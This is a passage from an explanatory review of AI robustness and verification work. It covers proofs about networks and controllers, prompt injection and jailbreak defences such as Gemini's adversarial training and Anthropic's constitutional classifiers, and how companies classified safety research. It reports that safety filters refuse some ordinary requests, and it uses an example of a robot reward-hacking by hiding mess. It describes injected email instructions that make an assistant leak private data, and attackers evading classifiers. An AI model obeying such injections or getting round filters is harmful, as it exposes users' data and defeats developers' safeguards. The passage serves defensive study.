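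TorchLean still relies on outside code that it does not verify for fast training and inference on graphics processors, and George and colleagues say openly which parts are unverified. They tested the system on examples such as robustness and simple control problems. TorchLean narrows the gap between the network in the proof and the network in the product, but it does not make large networks easier to bound.

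### A controller and the machine it controls

A proof about a network alone does not cover what happens after the network gives its answer. The collision-avoidance proofs show that certain networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. This does not guarantee that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they move and what advice comes next.

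Closed-loop verification checks whether a network and the machine it controls, which engineers call the plant, can reach an unsafe state from any starting state in a given set. The network reads the plant's state, such as its position and speed, and issues a command. The plant moves, and the cycle repeats.

A one-dimensional example shows why this is harder than checking the network once. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The network's command is

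u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

which is simply −x, and each cycle moves the vehicle to x + 0.5·u. The distance therefore halves every time. A vehicle that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of the centre after ten cycles.

Interval bounds don't capture the connection between x and u. If x lies between −1 and 1, they place u between −1 and 1 independently of x, so the bounds on the next position are −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half in each cycle, and after ten cycles it reaches from about −58 to 58.

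A linear relaxation preserves the connection between u and x. It bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines, which shows that u lies within 0.5 of −x. The next position is then within 0.25 of 0.5·x, so it lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The range shrinks by a quarter each cycle, and after ten cycles it extends only about 0.056 on either side. The true range is much smaller, but this bound is enough to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane.

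Checking a single cycle also proves a much stronger result that holds for all future time. Every position between −1 and 1 leads to another position between −1 and 1, so a vehicle that starts in that range can never leave it.

Larger systems rarely have such an obvious safe set, so researchers train a second network, called a safety certificate, to mark one out. A verifier then has to prove, over the whole range of states, that every state the certificate marks as safe satisfies the safety constraint and leads to another state marked as safe. The 2026 competition included 12 such networks, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These properties are the best answer to the complaint that verification is only local, because they cover every permitted state rather than neighbourhoods of a few examples.

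A separate annual competition covers the full closed-loop problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round for plants controlled by neural networks, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) competed on 12 benchmarks. The plants include hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden switches, such as a change of gear. The competition has far fewer entrants than the main verification competition, partly because errors in each cycle feed into the next.

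Every result of this kind depends on the equations for the plant, which may not accurately describe a real vehicle with worn tyres on a wet road. Engineers can widen the equations to allow for a range of friction values, which loosens the bounds, but only if they have thought to account for friction. Control engineers have always worked under this limitation, and a proof that holds for a good model of a simple machine is still very useful.

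### Circuits, small transformers and language models

Verification can also test explanations of how a network works. For example, researchers may believe that one part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour. To check this, they usually hold everything outside the circuit at fixed values and see whether the output stays the same on a sample of inputs. Even if it does, the outputs may differ after a small change to those inputs.

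Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the circuit agrees with the full network. They combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount for every input in a region. In a variant, they keep the circuit's input fixed and prove that the output holds for a range of values in the rest of the network.

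Hadad and colleagues' simplest algorithm for finding a small circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still holds. It can stop before it finds the smallest circuit, because some components can only be removed together. Suppose three components compute x2, x1 and x1, and the network combines them with "exclusive or", so that the two copies of x1 cancel. The algorithm keeps both copies because removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both would not. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of minimal circuit, and the stronger kinds are harder to find.

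In tests on standard image networks from verification research, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network under even tiny changes to the input, while the verified circuits matched it throughout the region. This is a real gain for interpretability, but the match doesn't show that either the circuit or the network behaves well.

Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks, but tools can prove some things about small ones. In tests by Troxell and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35 properties of single attention modules, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each piece of the input affects the others. However, the researchers had designed those modules to be robust. α,β-CROWN also did not resolve more than a third of the questions about the competition's small vision transformers.

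Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a frontier language model, partly because of size. The largest open-weight models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16, the biggest network in the competition. The inputs are also less restricted. The questions about VGG-16 allowed only small changes to one picture, while a user of a language model can type anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the pieces of words that such models read, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

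A language model also writes its answer one token at a time and reads each token back before choosing the next. This makes it a closed loop with hundreds or thousands of cycles, and loose bounds would grow with each cycle. If the model can run programs or search the web, the plant (the system the model acts on) includes the internet.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to specify what to prove. There is no formula for "this answer does not help anyone to make a weapon", because that depends on what the words mean and what the reader already knows. Troxell and colleagues suggest verifying the components of language models separately and combining the certificates. That might extend the methods to larger models, but it would not supply the missing specification.

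### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proofs should cover an AI system's effects rather than its network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who first reported adversarial examples in image networks, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, since few useful predictions about the world are certain.

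For the vehicle in its lane, the world model is the rule that each cycle moves it from x to x + 0.5·u, the specification is that x stays between −1 and 1, and the verifier is the linear relaxation. The aim is to do the same for power grids or medical trials. The verifier can sometimes check a plan the network proposes instead of the network itself, and let the plan go ahead only if it comes with a proof. A very large, poorly understood model could then do useful work without anyone having to trust it.

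The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme built on these ideas and directed by Dalrymple.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world itself. Proving that a new DNA sequence could not harm anyone would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its starting state, and neither exists. Dickson argues that better AI would not quickly supply them, because the obstacle is a lack of knowledge about the world rather than a shortage of mathematicians.

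The proposal's supporters accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a world model. They can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models to certify bridges and aircraft, and that a cautious model may get many details wrong and still be right about what is dangerous. How convincing this reply is depends on the task. Engineers know the equations for a power grid and can name the failures they fear, whereas the world model for a general assistant that talks to millions of people would have to include those people. The closest existing proofs cover controllers with half a dozen state variables, so even the favourable cases are far beyond what has been proved.

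### Proofs of which model answered, and proofs about code

Two other lines of work go by the name of verification and have a different purpose.

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. A customer who pays for one model may get the output of a cheaper one, or of one that an attacker has tampered with, and cannot reliably tell from the text alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how the provider first commits to a particular model, then attaches to each response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short certificate that lets others check that a computation was done correctly without repeating it or seeing its secret parts.

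*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for provable inference, which rules out everyday use but might be acceptable for spot checks. Anthropic also thinks such proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve can prove that the promised model wrote an answer, but not that the answer is good. If a user tricks the model into writing instructions for a poison, the proof is still valid.

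The other line of work uses language models to write formal proofs, and it has progressed quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a machine-checked proof of the theorem, built from the axioms of mathematics, that AI completed in 11 days. Proofs about software have long been rare because they take so much expert labour. If AI can do most of that labour, many more programs could come with a proof.

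In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, describes a smaller case at the cryptography company Succinct. The company had built VEIL, a tool for adding secrecy to certain cryptographic proofs, on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a replacement for careful human review.

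People still have to check that the formal specification matches what they want. Suppose a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is easy to fix for sorting because everyone agrees on what sorting is.

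Such proofs concern the code, so a developer can accept a proved program without trusting the model that wrote it. For the same reason, they give no assurance about what the model will do with its next request.

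## Adversarial inputs to language models and the safeguards around them

Nobody can prove that a large language model will never give a harmful answer, so the companies that sell them rely on training, filters and attempts to break their own systems. They worry about two main kinds of input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger, and the assistant follows it.

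Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both adversarial examples in the broad sense. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "indirect prompt injection" for malicious instructions hidden in data the model processes, and "direct prompt injection" for malicious text that the user supplies, which includes jailbreaks.

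### What changes when the input is text

Attacks on image classifiers adjust the input in small steps along the gradient, which is impossible with text because tokens are discrete. The gradient may point towards a mixture of two words, but the attacker has to enter one or the other. This makes it harder to search for attacks automatically, but it doesn't make the models safer.

There is no agreed definition of a small change to a text. Deleting the word "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. No distance bound ε therefore separates the variants that should get the same answer from those that shouldn't. Attackers also have no reason to stay close to an original text, because a jailbreak doesn't have to look harmless to anyone who reads it.

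Adversarial training needs a set of perturbations to search, which is a problem for language models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that developers can judge whether a given rewording changes the right answer, but cannot efficiently explore all possible rewordings in advance. The researchers compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones.

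The specification is vaguer too, and human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer gives too much help with something harmful. Large tests therefore use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes affect the results.

### Harmless on average

To make a chat model helpful and harmless, developers typically collect human judgements of its answers and train it to produce the kind people prefer. This improves its behaviour in conversations like those used in training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the improvement also holds for inputs chosen to cause harm.

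The best automatic text attacks of the time made Vicuna, a chat model with this kind of training, produce toxic language in at most 8 percent of cases. This could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers used brute force on an older model, GPT-2, to build test cases in which a successful attack was known to exist. The better of two attacks succeeded in 11 percent of these cases, and in only 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that the model was safe.

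Carlini and colleagues found that altered images made every image-reading chat model they tested produce toxic text, in every trial. They conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks were known for all top models.

### Training Gemini against prompt injection

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether injected text could make the company's Gemini models leak private data. For each scenario they generated 2,000 conversations, each with a different made-up secret, such as a passport number. An automated attacker tuned its text on some of the conversations, and the researchers measured its success on others. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini issued a working command that sent the correct secret to the attacker. A program can check this, so the test avoids most of the problems with graders.

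Under the strongest of three attack methods, Gemini 2.0 without defences leaked secret information in more than 70 percent of test conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

For the next model, Gemini 2.5, the team adapted adversarial training:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email or a calendar and has access to made-up private data.
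2. Run the automated attacks and keep thousands of injected texts that succeed.
3. For each success, produce the response that Gemini should have given, which carries out the user's request and ignores the injected instruction. A separate check removes responses that still obey the attacker.
4. Train the model on these pairs, and add reinforcement learning on similar attacks.

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the share of test conversations in which an attack adapted to each model obtained a passport number. TAP and Actor Critic search for attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of arbitrary tokens.

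| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89 to 42 percent. Training stopped almost all attacks made of arbitrary tokens, but it was much less effective against attacks in fluent language and barely affected the best attack on the unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have offset some of the benefit, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

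They also ran an easier test, in which they took 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0 and gave them unchanged to Gemini 2.5. The success rate fell from 92 percent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. As with image classifiers, testing with attacks that weren't adapted to the defence made it look much stronger than it was. Even the results from adaptive attacks may overstate Gemini 2.5's robustness, because its training used the same three attack methods as the test.

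The training seems to have done little harm to ordinary performance. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, although this doesn't show how it would have scored without the training.

The researchers placed a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the hardest case, TAP in the calendar scenario, this helped more than the training. The warning alone reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8 percent, and the warning combined with Gemini 2.5's training reduced it to 6.2 percent. However, the warning conflicts with requests a user may legitimately make, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple one-step scenarios and would do worse against more complicated attacks.

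### Filters on what goes in and comes out

Anthropic put its main defence against jailbreaks outside the chat model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate language models to recognise dangerous exchanges. One scores the user's prompt, while the other scores the answer after every token and stops the response as soon as the score passes a threshold.

The classifiers' training data come from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them and disguise some as jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in many forms. Harmless prompts and answers from other sources help limit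 false alarms.

The goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. An amateur trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers about many steps. If there are ten steps, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. The steps are not really independent, since a trick that works on one question often works on the next. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, and this calculation would not apply to it.

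Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | Prototype | Deployable version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | About 183 active participants, an estimated 4,720 hours | Thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks |
| Result | Nobody got all ten target questions answered | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5% |
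| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than before |
| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

The prototype's testers could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. None of the 113 reports reached that level on all ten questions. When the organisers required the same detail as an unrestricted model, no participant got more than six answers, even with all their reports combined. The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of getting past the classifiers.

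Human attackers had tested only a version of the filter that refused 44 percent of ordinary requests, which made it useless as a product. The deployable version faced only automated attacks that did not adapt to it. Anthropic later gave the exact success rate of those attacks as 4.4 percent.

In a smaller comparison on a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16 percent of the time. Harmlessness training alone reduced this only to 14 percent. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. The starting rate is low, probably because many testers had already altered their questions to get past the filters.

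### The second generation

Further testing at Anthropic showed that attackers could sometimes get past classifiers that examined the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. Evading the filters often also weakens the model's answers. A Claude model's accuracy on hard science questions dropped from 74 percent to 49 percent under one evasion method and 32 percent under another.

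The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the old pair, so the team added a lighter first stage that passes on only suspicious exchanges. If the first stage uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and a tenth of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little more compute but doesn't block the user, so that stage can be oversensitive.

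The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the chat model has already computed while writing its answer. If a is the list of those internal values at some token, the probe's estimate is

probability of harm = σ(w·a + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

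Each label used to train the probe applies to a whole conversation, but two conversations may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate throughout that opening. The researchers therefore averaged the raw score z over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^z. A position with a score of −4 counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 2, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

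When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Paid testers attacked all four systems in the next table, using eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

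| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well measured. The final system refused 0.05 percent of queries during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below the 0.38 percent reported in 2025. At a billion queries a day, that rate would still mean 500,000 refusals, some of them justified.

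The evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so one or none would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The final system also protected a different model, and the question set changed partway through the series. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. The two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort.

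### Time to think

Zaremba and colleagues studied a defence that needs no training on attacks. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI could control how much computation its o1-preview and o1-mini models spent on those steps. The researchers varied this computation and the attacker's effort separately.

The first experiments used tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained injected instructions to print a certain word. As thinking time increased, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero. On some tasks it rose at first, apparently because a model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

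By contrast, an automated attacker that could rephrase requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the model thought. It often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking any rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the specification to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law reliably, but it doesn't settle what a vague law was meant to forbid.

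Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much thinking time it had. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of thinking time, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Thinking time | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

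The setting with the most thinking roughly doubled the testers' work. This is useful, particularly since extra thinking also improves ordinary answers, but having to make 23 attempts will not stop a determined person.

Later work found limits to the benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same improvement in smaller open models, but more thinking made the models less robust when their intermediate steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so thinking time seems to work better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

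### Figures from 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). The company responded by training a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, a language model that learns by self-play, trying to break other models while they learn to resist it. It succeeded in 84 percent of attack scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 and has kept it private. According to Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026), the system works too well to release.

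| Model | Date of report | Test | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Hard direct injections | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct injections | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect injections | 97.13% |

The October figures are OpenAI's own, reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). They can't be compared directly with Gemini 2.5's much worse results from 2025 because the tests differ. The indirect figure matters most for agents that read web pages and email. If each malicious document independently had a 2.87 percent chance of working, 24 documents would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. A new kind of attack could also succeed more often than those in the test.

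Training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model more resistant to them. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of injections, and warns that a large collection may contain many repeats of the same attack. Similarly, image classifiers trained on one narrow family of attacks did not resist others.

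Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, and its classifiers still block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

The filters now help determine who may use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. A flaw in Fable's filters could therefore give the public abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted organisations.

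### Monitoring and repair

None of these companies treats its model as secure by itself. Shi and colleagues argue that because nobody can list all possible attacks, robustness requires defence in depth, with protection in the model, the application around it and the systems that run it. Each layer increases the effort an attack requires and may push the attacker towards methods that are easier to detect.

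Detection is useful because most attackers fail many times before they succeed. The testers of Anthropic's final classifier system made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. A company that monitors its traffic can notice an account that keeps triggering the filters and suspend it. But someone who downloads an image classifier or a language model with public weights can search for attacks in private for as long as they like, and can run the language model without the filters.

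Separate classifiers are also easier to repair than the chat model. Sharma and colleagues designed theirs so that developers could add a new threat to the constitution, generate fresh examples and retrain. Testing the whole product can reveal faults outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak in their contest depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

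Another approach is to limit what a deceived model can do. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with systems such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component. A program outside the model could, for example, refuse to send email to any address that the user has not approved. Unlike "do not be misled", that rule is precise enough that developers could test, and perhaps prove, that the program follows it.

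Rapid repair works best when a company can tolerate the first failure. If an attacker uses an injected instruction to steal one person's data, the repair can protect later users but can't undo the theft. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2023 that if sufficiently advanced models could threaten humanity, as some researchers believe, even one successful attack would be devastating.

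## How AI companies have classified this research

AI companies now present their defences against jailbreaks as safety work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper co-written by two future founders of Anthropic, listed neither attacks on machine learning systems nor proofs about their behaviour among its safety problems. Since then, the companies' safety plans have come to cover attacks routinely. DeepMind included proofs in its safety work by 2019, but its 2025 plan for advanced AI mentioned them only as a longer-term possibility.

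### The first lists

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats verification as a safety topic, giving it its own heading and describing it as a way to become highly confident that a system meets a set of formal constraints. The approach was modeled on work with ordinary software such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. The paper also warns that verification is harder when a system learns. The available statistical guarantees mostly apply to unrealistically simple settings, and even there they need impractically large numbers of examples.

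Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose a different set of topics. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

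- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for a tidy office by covering up the mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it cannot ask people about every object it might throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

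Adversarial examples do not fit this definition well, because an attacker causes the failure on purpose. Amodei and colleagues put them in a closing section on related work, under security, which covers what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. They listed the misuse of AI to harm people as a separate topic. A modern filter that stops users from getting weapons instructions would belong under security and misuse, outside the five problems.

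In the same closing section, Amodei and colleagues praised other researchers for verifying the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but added that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. In 2017, Reluplex proved properties of collision-avoidance networks, but those networks were so small that the 2016 judgement still held for most networks then in use.

The five problems were closely related to work on adversarial examples and verification. Distributional shift, like an adversarial attack, can make a system confidently give a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input, and Amodei and colleagues wanted statistical assurances about how often that would happen. They also suggested that a learned system should satisfy a contract about its behaviour, as software components do. One of their examples was reachability analysis, in which a system performs as well as it can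 while always remaining able to return to a region known to be safe. This is similar to closed-loop verification of controllers.

In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* classified adversarial examples as a safety problem as well as a security one. It called them "a concrete problem in AI safety", echoing the title of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI said they were worth working on because researchers could make progress in the short term and the problem was hard enough to need a serious effort. Adversarial examples showed that simple systems could already behave in ways their designers did not intend, although people usually thought of AI safety as the task of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. For example, a barely visible change to the screen could make an agent playing Pong move its paddle the wrong way.

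Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote that post, already specialised in adversarial examples and stood to benefit from the new label. The post also ended by inviting readers to join OpenAI. These interests do not make the classification wrong, but the attacks themselves had not changed since 2016.

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had changed their categories by 2021. Dan Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) proposed four problems for machine learning safety. The first was robustness, which they described as withstanding hazards, and the others were monitoring, alignment and reducing hazards in deployment.

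### DeepMind's scheme and its verification group

DeepMind arrived at a similar grouping in a different way. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) built a set of small simulated worlds to test whether agents behave safely. In each world, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. The researchers call bad behavior a robustness problem if the two match, and a specification problem if they differ, because the agent has then been pursuing the wrong goal. They classify adversaries as a robustness problem, along with distributional shift and safe exploration.

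In 2018 DeepMind's safety team added assurance as a third category alongside specification and robustness. The scheme spread beyond the company, and CSET built a series of briefs around the same categories. CSET describes robustness as staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance as making systems easy for people to analyse and understand, and specification as matching behaviour to the designer's intentions. One of its briefs is called "Robustness and Adversarial Examples".

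Most adversarial examples fit clearly into one of the scheme's categories. The sloth that a network labels a race car is a robustness problem, because the developers wanted the right behavior but the network didn't produce it. The handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 is a specification problem, because the requirement was wrong. Proofs are harder to classify, because a certificate of robustness is a result about robustness but also helps people check a system, which is the purpose of assurance.

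DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group avoided the question by treating testing, training and proof as one programme. Kohli and colleagues set it out in March 2019 as three connected tasks:

1. Search efficiently for inputs on which a system violates its specification.
2. Train systems to meet the specification as well as to fit their training examples.
3. Prove that a trained system meets it for every input in a stated set.

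Each task makes up for a weakness in the one before, since a search can miss failures and training alone guarantees nothing.

This programme dropped the distinction between accidents and attacks that had kept adversarial examples off the 2016 list. The DeepMind group also treated an adversary as a testing tool, for example when searching for mazes in which navigation agents fail. Besides tolerance of small changes to an image, the specifications could require a system to obey a safety constraint or make predictions that agree with the laws of physics.

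The group had seven named members and was led by Pushmeet Kohli. DeepMind also had a separate technical team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle almost any intellectual task. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Kohli called the two "sister teams". He said they shared techniques, but his team worked on the problems of current systems, while the AGI team worked on very hard problems that it expected to arise within a few years.

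Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that two years earlier many people had considered these two kinds of problem quite different. Kohli agreed that researchers were gradually coming to see them as related, but said one important difference was that a system with a single job needs only a limited language for stating what it should do, whereas nobody knows what that language would be for a system that can attempt any task. The same problem now makes it hard to prove things about chatbots.

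Kohli also doubted that robustness was a separate field. He thought every machine learning researcher should ask whether a system will behave as intended on new inputs. If he is right, robustness work could spread throughout a company's research, and the company might not need a separate group for it.

The programme's plans had mixed success at DeepMind. Kohli and colleagues wanted to use AI to find failures in other AI, provide public tools for testing and verification, extend the work beyond small changes to images, and build systems that learn specifications from incomplete human instructions. OpenAI later used AI to find failures on a large scale with GPT-Red. Researchers outside DeepMind set up RobustBench and the annual verification competition, which now provide common tests. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which learn from plain-language rules, come close to the last goal,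 but there is no proof that they apply the rules correctly.

By the time of the interview, Kohli also ran DeepMind's science programme, including its work on protein structure. Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. None of the seven members of the 2019 group is among its thirty authors. Three of the thirty, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, had worked on the simulated worlds of 2017. The author list suggests that the plan came from the AGI safety side of the company, though it doesn't show where the seven went or what they work on now. The plan adopts much more of the 2019 programme's testing and training than of its proofs.

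### Eighty safety papers

Companies' publications give some idea of where their effort goes, beyond the priorities they describe in their taxonomies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on research that could help companies develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse.

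To be included, a paper had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who listed one as an affiliation. The researchers searched the websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for titles containing certain safety-related terms. They put each paper in the category that fitted best, based mostly on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

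| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

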